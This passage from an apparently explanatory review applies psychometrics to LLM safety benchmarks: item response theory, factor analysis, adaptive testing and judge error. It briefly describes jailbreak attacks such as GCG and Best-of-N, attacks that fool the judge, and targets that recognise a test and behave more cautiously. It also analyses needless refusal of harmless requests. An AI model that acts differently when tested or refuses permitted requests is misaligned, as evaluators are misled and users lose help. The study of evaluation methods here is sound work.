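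The priors also affect where zero lies. Zero is probably far below the average model's robustness. For the average to be 0, the ten models below 95% would have to average less than −8 to balance the other 67, even if nearly all of those were at the bottom of their range, which is implausible. The likely cause is that the fit also assumes prompt difficulties follow a bell curve around 0. Because there are many more prompts than models, this assumption keeps the difficulties near 0 and pushes the robustness values up. The gap between two models is therefore more meaningful than a single value such as 6.06.

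Judging errors can also change the gaps. Suppose a judge wrongly labels one in 200 safe responses as unsafe. The model with one unsafe response would then have about six, and the model with 43 would have about 48. The gap in log-odds would shrink from 3.8 to 2.1, even though the judge's error rate was the same for both models. Errors of this size are realistic. When Zhang and colleagues had other judges label a sample of their data, DeepSeek's attack success rate was 1.95% according to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.60% according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of more than 16 responses in 1,000. Counting only the highest safety category as safe is another problem, because a response that falls just short of that category gets the same label as detailed help with a crime.

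The difference across the whole range, from 43 unsafe responses to one, is far too large to be chance. Spagliardi and colleagues found that raw scores on a random quarter or so of the prompts ranked ten held-out models much as all 1,000 did, with a correlation of 0.96. This figure is somewhat inflated because the quarter is part of the full set, and the ten models could include some that scored below 95%. It is reasonable to say that a model at 6 is safer on this benchmark than one at 1, but not that it is safer than one at 5.5.

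Telling the safest models apart requires harder prompts, because a different formula cannot add information that the responses lack. On HarmBench, 19 of the 77 models scored between 95% and 100%, while no model exceeded 95% on AIR-Bench, SafetyBench or WMDP.

### How factor analysis counts traits

So far, each model has had a single robustness value per benchmark. If safety is one trait, a model that does well on one benchmark should usually do well on the others. Factor analysis tests this by finding the fewest hidden traits, called factors, that can account for the correlations between benchmarks.

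A benchmark's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. If three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their correlations should be 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. If a fourth benchmark correlates strongly with the third but not at all with the first, one factor can't explain all the results, and the analysis needs another.

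Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variation that the factor explains. In the example, the shares are 81%, 64% and 25%, so the factor explains 57% of the variation overall. An eigenvalue also measures how much variation a factor captures. Researchers often compare the first eigenvalue with the second, and a high ratio means one factor dominates.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied this method to the 134 models with complete labels, using each model's eight robustness estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. On a common index of fit, where 0.95 or more is acceptable, two factors reached 0.88 and three 0.97. The researchers chose three and named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

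| Benchmark | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | fine-tuned language model | refusal strictness |
| AHB | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | language model | refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | text-similarity model | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | phrase search | contextual harm |
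| Health-ORSC | phrase search | contextual harm |

### At least two traits, and perhaps a third

Other checks gave conflicting results on the third factor. One method keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data would produce. One version of this method kept three factors and another kept two.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted a multidimensional IRT model directly to the 134 models' responses to 5,055 prompts. With two traits, the formula is

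P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Each AI system has two trait values, θ₁ and θ₂, and each prompt has a separate discrimination for each trait. The constant d sets how easy the prompt is overall. The version with two traits had the best Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The researchers also used log-likelihood to measure how well each version predicted the responses of AI systems left out of the fit. Adding a second trait improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The researchers conclude that there are at least two traits and treat the third as less certain.

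The contextual-harm factor seems the weakest. It comes mainly from a correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks scored by searching for set phrases. A model that words its refusals unusually could lose points on both, so the correlation may come partly from the scoring method. Relabelling both sets of responses with a language-model judge would test this. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, so its content gives little reason to group it with a health benchmark rather than with HarmBench.

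The truthfulness factor also has only two benchmarks, and one of them, Do-Not-Answer, is a set of harmful requests. The researchers say the factor names summarize the patterns they found and still need validation.

### Why another study found one trait

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from responses to MultiJail that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required before fitting a single trait. On XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

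The two studies may disagree because their tests cover different behaviour. MultiJail varies the language and the type of harm, but nearly all its prompts test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the same judge labels every response. The eight benchmarks in the August study also test truthfulness and whether a model refuses harmless requests, and they use several kinds of judge. The factors for truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. MultiJail does not test truthfulness, so it could not reveal this as a separate trait.

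We can check this explanation using only the benchmarks most closely tied to refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89. If we reverse the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, its correlations with those two are 0.67 and 0.77. The correlation matrix for these three benchmarks has an eigenvalue ratio of about 7.3, so the August data would also appear to have one dominant trait if the suite had been narrower. The close match with MultiJail's 7.37 is a coincidence, since one analysis uses three benchmark estimates and the other uses individual prompts.

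Coverage may not explain all of the disagreement between benchmarks. The August study's five harmful-request benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.57, much lower than the 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Different judges or styles of request could account for some of this.

The lower ratio on XSafety has two plausible causes. XSafety may involve more than one trait, because it includes attacks such as goal hijacking, which tries to divert a model from its task. Its data are also noisier, because Zhang and colleagues ran it once but ran MultiJail ten times. In their simulation of data with only one trait, the first component (similar to a first factor) explained 24% of the variance with one response per prompt, 73% with ten and more than 85% with thirty. Noise in individual responses can therefore hide a dominant trait. This noise is less of a problem in the August factor analysis,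 where each robustness estimate combines hundreds of responses.

Models can have different weak spots even when one factor is dominant. On MultiJail, agreement between models on which types of harm were hardest to resist was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. A single robustness value is a reasonable summary of how often a model refuses the harmful requests in MultiJail, but using it to predict how the model handles a different kind of attack would be risky.

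### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

OR-Bench-Hard loads on the same factor as HarmBench but with the opposite sign. Its prompts are harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores 1 for each one it answers. In the August study, models that did better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

A model can improve its HarmBench score by refusing more requests of every kind or by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows four imaginary models.

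| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Cautious | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Discerning | 95% | 90% | 92.5% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Scores on the two kinds of benchmark correlate negatively when the models in a pool differ mainly in caution, and positively when they differ mainly in discernment. The negative correlations in the August study therefore suggest that its models differed more in caution than in discernment, at least on prompts as deceptive as those in OR-Bench-Hard. They don't prove that developers must accept more mistaken refusals to get a safer model.

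Robustness estimates based on harmful prompts alone cannot separate the cautious model from the discerning one, since both refuse 95% of those prompts. IRT does not solve this, because the model that refuses everything would get the highest robustness estimate of the four, however carefully the researchers estimated prompt difficulty.

Harmless prompts in a supposedly harmful set also raise the scores of models that refuse needlessly, and MultiJail seems to contain some. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful MultiJail's 315 English prompts looked, and it rated 45 as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One of the 45 is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online.

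Averaging the two kinds of benchmark makes their scores partly cancel out, because the average correlation between pairs of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the average correlation to 0.78 and made the combined ranking easier to reproduce from a small number of prompts. However, the reversed score gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so it measures strictness consistently but is a poor measure of what most people want from a safe model.

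The researchers recommend reporting each trait separately and justifying the weights in any combined score. The right weights depend on how the system is used. Many mistaken refusals might be acceptable in a service that handles dangerous biological information, but a general medical helpline could do harm by refusing ordinary questions.

### Different traits within one benchmark

A benchmark can also mix prompts that measure different things. To find such mixtures, Ai2 fitted a multidimensional IRT model to the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks tested safety and six tested reasoning, but the fitting procedure did not use these labels. Ai2 found two main traits, which it identified as safety and general reasoning, and found the same two each time it repeated the analysis.

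The table gives the size of the correlation between each benchmark's score and each of the two traits. It omits the signs because the direction of a fitted trait is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | Safety | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| StrongReject | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| XSTest | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| ToxiGen | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| WMDP | 0.21 | 0.89 |
| BBQ | 0.06 | 0.85 |

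BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, but its score is almost unrelated to the safety trait. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer it, a model must track who did what and use the evidence in the text, so a wrong answer may reflect poor reasoning rather than prejudice.

On WMDP, models with stronger general reasoning got lower scores, because models score higher on the test when they lack dangerous knowledge. The June study included the biology part of WMDP, so a high fitted "robustness" there may only mean that a model knows little biology. The 2PL still reproduced the raw ranking well, so agreement with raw scores does not show that a benchmark measures resistance to harmful requests.

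In HarmBench, the safety trait was closely related to ordinary harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email, and to requests that came with background material. It was much less closely related to requests for copyrighted text, such as the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Two models with the same HarmBench score could therefore differ in how often they help with crimes if one refuses more requests for copyrighted text.

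The extra detail helps predict individual responses. Ai2 hid some results and predicted whether each was a pass or a fail. BenchMIRT was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average score on the benchmark. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may show a different pattern.

The traits an analysis finds also depend on which benchmarks it includes. In WildJailbreak, 250 of the 2,250 prompts are harmless and test for over-refusal. Ai2 found that performance on these prompts was more closely related to general reasoning than to safety, which fits the idea that recognising a harmless request takes discernment. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, so they could not test whether performance on OR-Bench-Hard, another over-refusal test, also depends on reasoning.

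## Choosing prompts by their estimated difficulty

Once researchers have estimated the difficulty of each prompt in a large bank, they can test a new model on any part of the bank and still place it on the common scale. If an earlier study had found a difficulty of −1 for E and 2 for H, A's score of 88% on E would give it a robustness of 1, and B's score of 50% on H would give it a robustness of 2, even if A and B shared no prompts.

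Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tried this on general benchmarks and on AIR-Bench. For each benchmark, they left one model out of the calibration, then scored it on 50 easy and 50 hard sets of 100 questions each. On AIR-Bench, the range of Rasch estimates included the model's value on the full benchmark. The plain averages formed two clusters, one for the easy sets and one for the hard sets, and neither included that value. This is direct evidence that known difficulties can correct for unequal prompts, although it comes from one model per benchmark.

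### Fisher information

Some prompts in a bank are more useful than others for testing a particular model. If a model is almost certain to pass a prompt, we learn little when it does. Statisticians measure this usefulness by Fisher information, which under the 2PL is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of a safe response. For a model of robustness 1 and a prompt of difficulty −1 and discrimination 1, P is 0.881 and the information is 0.881 × 0.119, or 0.10. If the prompt's difficulty is 1, P is 0.5 and the information is 0.25, which is the most that a prompt of discrimination 1 can provide. Doubling the discrimination to 2 raises this to 1.0.

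| Prompt | Information at robustness 1 | Information at robustness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty −1, discrimination 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Difficulty 1, discrimination 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Difficulty 1, discrimination 2 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Information adds up across prompts. If we ignore the prior, the standard error of a robustness estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To get a standard error of 0.25 for the model with robustness 1, a tester would need about 152 prompts like the one in the top row, 64 like the one in the middle row, or 16 like the one in the bottom row.

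High discrimination makes a prompt more informative only for models whose robustness is close to the prompt's difficulty. For a model of robustness 3, the prompt with discrimination 2 provides less information than the otherwise identical prompt with discrimination 1, because the model is almost certain to pass it. In a simulated training run in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, the most informative questions from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, were very easy at the start of training and very hard at the end, so no single short test would have been best throughout.

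### The adaptive loop

Computerized adaptive testing, which educational researchers were using by the 1980s, chooses each question based on the answers so far. To test a language model, the program starts with a guess about the model's robustness, usually 0. It finds the prompt that would be most informative at that value, sends it to the model and gets a label from the judge. It then re-estimates robustness from all the labels so far and chooses the next prompt. It stops when the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

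The table shows four steps using a bank with one prompt at every tenth of a unit of difficulty, all with discrimination 1. The estimates use the same bell-curve prior as before.

| Step | Difficulty of chosen prompt | Response | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | safe | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.4 | safe | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.7 | unsafe | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | safe | 0.70 | 0.71 |

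At step 4 the program takes the prompt at 0.5 because it has already used the one at 0.4. The standard error falls slowly. Reducing it to 0.3 would take at least 41 prompts of this kind, but 11 could be enough if they all had a discrimination of 2. Very short tests therefore depend on a supply of highly discriminating prompts, and some of the highest discrimination estimates are partly due to chance.

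The raw score from an adaptive test means very little. When all prompts have equal discrimination, the program keeps choosing ones that the model has about an even chance of passing, so models of robustness 1 and 2 would both score near 50%, and only their estimated robustness would distinguish them. Choosing a fixed set of questions by their information can also distort raw scores. Dhar and colleagues found that accuracy on such a set was about 6 points lower than on the full benchmark in one case and about 8 points higher in another.

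### Fixed short tests

A fixed short test gives every model the same informative prompts. It is simpler to run, and its raw scores can be compared across models, but it cannot suit weak and strong models equally well.

Spagliardi and colleagues compared several ways to build one. The simplest adds up each prompt's information over all the calibration models and keeps the prompts with the highest totals. This can fill the test with prompts that suit the most crowded part of the scale. Another method adds prompts one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the models' combined standard errors, so it favours prompts for models that the test has measured poorly so far. With 51 prompts from Anthropic Red Team, the correlation with the full ranking was 0.68 for the simplest method and 0.87 for the one-at-a-time method. Adaptive testing reached 0.91, and random prompts reached 0.79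 at best.

### How much the choice of prompts saves

To test these methods, Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models, estimated the prompts' properties from the other models, and checked how well a short test ranked the ten. The table shows how many prompts adaptive testing needed to reach a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking by full safety score, and how closely the better of two random methods matched that ranking with the same number of prompts.

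| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Adaptive prompts needed | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 at 3,000 |

Where adaptive testing reached a correlation of 0.90, it used at least 80% fewer prompts, and on AIR-Bench it used 99.9% fewer. But 0.90 is a fairly loose standard for ten models. If the safest model fell to fourth place and the next three each moved up one place, the correlation would still be 0.93.

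Random selection also caught up quickly on some benchmarks, matching adaptive testing at about 50 prompts on AIR-Bench. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating prompts, so adaptive testing soon uses them up while random sampling picks up more of them by chance. The claim about random sampling is doubtful, because 50 random prompts would include only about 1% of the highly discriminating ones. A simpler explanation is that most AIR-Bench prompts produce similar rankings of models, so almost any 50 are enough.

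On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive testing was still at 0.82 after 3,000. Only 19 models were left to calibrate more than 11,000 questions, so many of the high discrimination estimates were probably due to chance. Spreading the questions evenly over four bands of difficulty raised adaptive testing from 0.82 to 0.91, which suggests that unrestricted selection had also drawn questions from too narrow a range of difficulty.

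Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated prompts on three quarters of their models and predicted the full benchmark scores of the rest. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, predictions from about ten adaptively selected prompts had 18% to 34% less error than predictions from ten random ones. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 prompts. By 50 prompts, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

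Adaptive selection makes a ten-prompt test more accurate, but it doesn't account for the 97% to 99% saving the researchers describe, since ten random prompts would save exactly as much. If the error of a random test shrinks with the square root of its length, ten adaptive prompts are about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. That gain is useful when a human expert has to judge every response, but small when a program can label thousands cheaply.

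Adaptive testing did better on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. With 25 prompts, its error was 22% lower than that of a random test, which needed about 55 prompts to match it. Beyond 100 prompts, there was no clear difference. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores in the combined score raised the correlation between a random 25-prompt ranking and the full ranking from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing prompts produced.

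They also built a fixed 25-prompt test for each of their three traits. Compared with random tests of the same length, these tests reduced the error from 0.062 to 0.047 for refusal strictness and from 0.048 to 0.041 for truthfulness. For contextual harm, the least certain of the three traits, the error fell only from 0.067 to 0.065.

The two studies appear to reach opposite results on HarmBench. Spagliardi and colleagues found no clear advantage for adaptive testing, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a substantial one at ten prompts. Both results could be right, because the June study measured rankings, the August study measured errors in predicted scores, and they used different models and different versions of the benchmark.

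Evidence from capability tests is also mixed. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports that estimates from 41 HellaSwag questions closely matched those from the full bank. But in *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), neither of two selection rules based on Fisher information reliably beat random selection at recovering a full ranking. Truong and colleagues report that adaptive testing needed on average 53% fewer questions than random testing, and up to 86% fewer, to reach the same reliability. However, they tested 200 simulated models, which, unlike real models, don't depart from the Rasch model.

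Calibration also requires many models to answer the whole bank first. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend the method for benchmarks that testers will reuse often or that are expensive to judge. They spent about $3.50 per model to run two multiple-choice benchmarks in full, so a shorter version would save little money. Sharing calibration results can spare other testers from repeating the work. Truong and colleagues have published difficulties for 22 datasets and built adaptive testing into HELM, the evaluation project behind HELM Safety.

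### Predicting difficulty from the text

A new prompt's difficulty is normally unknown until many models have answered it. Truong and colleagues tried to estimate difficulty from the prompt's wording instead, using data from 172 language models on 22 datasets. Most of the datasets tested general abilities, but one was the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, with 5,236 prompts and 41 models.

A language model, Llama-3-8B, first turned each question into 4,096 numbers that represent its content. A linear formula then converted these numbers into a difficulty. The researchers chose the formula's weights to make the observed responses as likely as possible, much as difficulties are chosen in an ordinary calibration. For questions left out of the fitting, the predicted difficulties explained responses about as well as ordinary estimates did.

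They then trained a language model to write questions at a requested difficulty. The model first learned from existing questions, then received a higher reward the closer a new question's predicted difficulty was to the target. For each request, it wrote 64 candidates, and the program kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. On test inputs, the average gap between predicted and target difficulty was 0.15, about a tenth of the gap without the reward and the search.

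This gap is the difference between the target difficulty and the predicted difficulty, and it doesn't take into account how models responded to the prompts. A generator trained using the predictor's estimates could learn wording that gets a high predicted difficulty but that real models handle easily. To show that the method works, researchers would need to test many models on prompts written for difficulties of, say, −1 and 2, and find that the difficulties estimated from the responses differ by about 3.

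Truong and colleagues generated two banks of 1,000 safety prompts in the style of AIR-Bench and ran them on 35 language models, with GPT-4 as the judge. For the eight models left out of the calibration, robustness on each generated bank correlated at 0.81 with robustness on the original prompts. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. The result suggests that generated prompts can rank models in broadly the same way as the original prompts, but not that the generated prompts' difficulties are accurate.

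The published examples also show why people need to read generated prompts. One is a request, repeated several times, for tips on starting a fire in a shed, and it is unclear whether answering it would be harmful.

### Difficulties that go out of date

Safety training can quickly make a difficulty estimate out of date, as with the leaked anchor whose difficulty fell from 1 to −1 for newer models. A program that still uses the old value gives a new model too much credit for passing. It also chooses the prompt for models of robustness 1, for which the prompt's information is now 0.10 rather than the 0.25 calculated from the old value.

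Two studies of capability tests found stable difficulty estimates, but neither result addresses this problem. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated question difficulties for a multiple-choice knowledge test from two random groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. Because both groups came from the same pool, this shows that the estimates are precise, but not that they will last. In *RIDE* (2025), adding five models to a group of 35 barely changed the difficulty ranking of 2,000 mathematics questions, but both fits included the same 35 models.

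*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tests a more realistic case, calibrating short tests on the weakest 50% or 70% of models and using them to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. Most methods did worse than the plain average of a random sample of questions, although one based partly on IRT held up better than most. This is a serious warning for capability tests, because new models are often stronger than those used for calibration. Nobody seems to have published the same test for safety prompts, where prediction errors could be larger because developers train against known attacks.

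Calibration can also discard prompts that would be useful later. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues left out 188 of their 5,255 prompts, including those on which every model got the same label. A prompt that every current model fails might be ideal for testing a much safer model, and one that they all pass could expose a future model whose safety has got worse.

*Growing Pains* proposes keeping old difficulties fixed while adding new prompts. This saves a lot of testing but assumes that the old values still hold. Testers could check this by adding a few dozen random prompts to each short test. If a new model passes some types of prompt much more often than the old difficulties predict, those types need recalibrating.

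### Short tests are easier to leak

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) describes the same problem in tests of people, who may remember questions from an earlier session. The usual solution is to replace most of the questions and repeat a few as anchors. With language models, the repeated prompts can end up in training data, and each leaked prompt affects the score more when the test is short.

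A model of robustness 1 should pass about five of ten prompts that all have difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. If two of the ten have leaked and the model now always passes them, it should pass about six, which raises its estimated robustness by 0.2 if the estimate uses no prior. In a test of 300 such prompts, two leaks would raise the estimate by less than 0.01.

Adaptive testing offers limited protection against developers training on the test prompts. If every test starts from an estimate of 0 and always takes the most informative prompt, every model gets the same first prompt. There are at most two possible second prompts and four possible third prompts, so the first three steps use at most seven prompts, however large the bank is. A developer that has seen a few test runs could train on these. Picking at random from the 20 or so most informative prompts would spread the exposure over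 more prompts and reduce precision only slightly.

Truong and colleagues propose using their generator to replace overused questions. This would help only if the new prompts are as difficult as the predictor estimates. Otherwise, replacing a leaked prompt would remove the error caused by the leak but introduce error from a wrong difficulty estimate.

### Informative prompts and grave harms

Fisher information, like difficulty and discrimination, does not measure severity. Suppose two prompts each have a discrimination of 1. If a model has a 99% chance of refusing a request for help with a nerve agent, that prompt's information is only about 0.01. A request for mildly offensive jokes that the model refuses half the time provides about 25 times as much. An adaptive program would therefore use the joke prompt and skip the nerve agent prompt.

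This makes sense if the aim is to estimate average robustness, but a safety tester may care most about the 1% chance that the AI system helps with the nerve agent. The estimate from other prompts can predict that chance only if the system's behavior fits the statistical model's assumptions. A system with an unusual gap in its knowledge of chemical weapons policy might get the same estimate as one without that gap.

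A six-prompt test also leaves out at least 308 of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories. It can still rank models well, because models that do badly in one category tend to do badly in others, but it can't show which categories a particular model fails in.

Quotas can fix part of this. The method that spreads prompts over four bands of difficulty could instead spread them over types of harm, though each quota would make the test longer or less precise. For the gravest harms, it seems better to give every model the same full set of prompts, however informative each one is. A tester could report those failures separately and use adaptive selection only for the other prompts.

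## Judge errors, random variation and altered behaviour under test

Every estimate of robustness and difficulty is based on labels of 1 and 0. A label can mislead because the judge made a mistake, the target happened to give an unusual response, or the target recognised a test and behaved more cautiously. The fitted model uses only the labels, so its estimates of robustness and difficulty include all of these effects unless researchers add other information.

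### How judge errors change an attack success rate

Let α be the true attack success rate (ASR), here the share of responses that really are unsafe. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues show that with one response per prompt, the measured rate is on average

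expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The first term is the unsafe responses that the judge catches, and the second is the safe responses it wrongly labels unsafe. In the example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly.

| | TPR | FPR | From unsafe responses | From false alarms | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
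| Second system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The judge is lenient towards the first system and strict towards the second, so the second looks less safe by 14 percentage points, although the two are equally safe. In log-odds the false gap is 0.57, more than half the distance between models A and B. The judge's accuracy does not reveal this bias, because it counts missed attacks and false alarms alike.

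False alarms matter most for very safe models. Suppose two models both give unsafe responses 2% of the time. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe responses from each, but wrongly flags 1% of safe responses from one model and 4% from the other. The measured rates of unsafe responses are then 2.8% and 5.7%.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite several real cases of judge error. An earlier jailbreak study found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often labelled harmful. They rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, the rule-based judge found that one attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

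### Which errors look like robustness and which like difficulty

Where an error ends up in an IRT model depends on what it varies with.

| The judge's errors depend on | They mainly change |
|---|---|
| the target's style of response | robustness (θ) |
| the prompt's subject or attack | difficulty (b) |
| a particular pairing of target and prompt | apparent DIF |
| neither | the spacing of the scale |

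The judge in the two-system example makes errors that depend on the target, so they change θ. Adding more prompts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

To see the other effects, we can rewrite the formula for safe labels:

P(labelled safe) = (1 − TPR) + (TPR − FPR) × P(safe)

However safe or unsafe the target is, the chance of a safe label stays between 1 − TPR and 1 − FPR. This floor and ceiling give the result the same form as the 4PL. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% for every model and prompt. A and B stay in the same order, but the log-odds gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4 on the easy set E and to 0.8 on the hard set H. Even uniform errors therefore violate the Rasch model's assumption that the gap is the same on every prompt.

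Suppose the judge wrongly flags 20% of refusals on one subject as unsafe, perhaps because they name a weapon, but makes no other mistakes. A model that responds safely to such a prompt 95% of the time is labelled safe only 76% of the time, so the prompt looks 1.8 units harder. For a model that responds safely half the time, the prompt looks only 0.4 units harder. A single change in the difficulty parameter b cannot describe both effects, and the error lowers the safest models' scores the most.

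In the multilingual study, Zhang and colleagues compared three language-model judges on 9,450 responses. The judges disagreed 17.7% of the time on the 100 prompt-language pairs with the largest DIF in either direction, and 9.8% of the time on the others. Across all pairs, though, disagreement correlated only weakly with the size of the DIF (about 0.10). Judge errors probably explain some of the extreme values but not most of the DIF. Errors that all three judges share would not appear in this comparison.

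Attacks can also exploit the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench prompts. One attack, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts, so it may favour prompts that fool the judge as well as prompts that get harmful help. Another, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten false successes. Both problems would make the attack look more effective than it is.

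People labelled 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but its counts and its description of the ratings fit 22%.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges performed only slightly better than chance on average.

That result is alarming, but it doesn't measure the judges' accuracy across all responses, because the audit covered only those that one judge had already marked as harmful. This left out the refusals that are easy to judge. Nobody labelled the responses that the first judge had marked as safe, so the audit also can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed.

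### Eight evaluators, the same responses

In many studies, the judge decides what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. Of the 76 papers, 39 used classifiers, 35 used language-model judges, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human labels, often in combination.

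The researchers then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same responses. They ran two attacks on two open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using all 520 AdvBench prompts. One researcher labelled the 1,040 responses to GCG, an attack that adds a string of odd characters to the prompt. The table compares those labels with the results from five of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
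|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal-phrase search | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

A study using the HarmBench classifier could conclude that Llama 3 was more robust, while one using OpenAI Moderation could conclude the opposite. The human labels show little difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the gap under OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant, and it came mostly from errors. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 responses, 32 of which contained refusal phrases, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, 14 of which produced misinformation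 such as fake news.

A total can look plausible despite these mistakes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 of the 1,040 responses, or 5.6%, close to the human figure of 4.6%. But only 13 of the 58 were successes according to the human labels.

The cutoff that turns a graded score into a yes or no also affects the ASR. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10, and the ASR stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff tested because most of the scores were close to 0 or 10.

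Judges can disagree without either making an error. Asked for fake news, Llama 3 told an absurd story about pirates demanding someone's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. An evaluator that counts any compliance as harm and one that requires a plausible harmful consequence measure different kinds of robustness, so correcting for error will not make them agree. The human labels are also one person's judgement under one criterion.

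Large differences remained whichever evaluator was used. The second attack, which disables a model's refusals by altering its internal activity, beat GCG by at least 58 points under all eight evaluators.

### A separate term for the judge

If some judges are simply stricter than others, researchers can add each judge's severity to the statistical model. Psychometricians developed this many-facet Rasch model for exams that several people mark. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries. For safe and unsafe labels, it becomes

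log-odds of a safe label = θ − b − ρ

where ρ is the judge's severity. Suppose a strict judge (ρ = 0.5) labels all of A's responses and a lenient one (ρ = −0.5) labels all of B's. The gap between A and B then looks like 2 instead of 1. The labels alone cannot reveal the mistake, because each judge has worked on only one model. If both judges label some of the same responses, their disagreement shows how much stricter one is. This is a cheap link, because nobody has to run the targets again.

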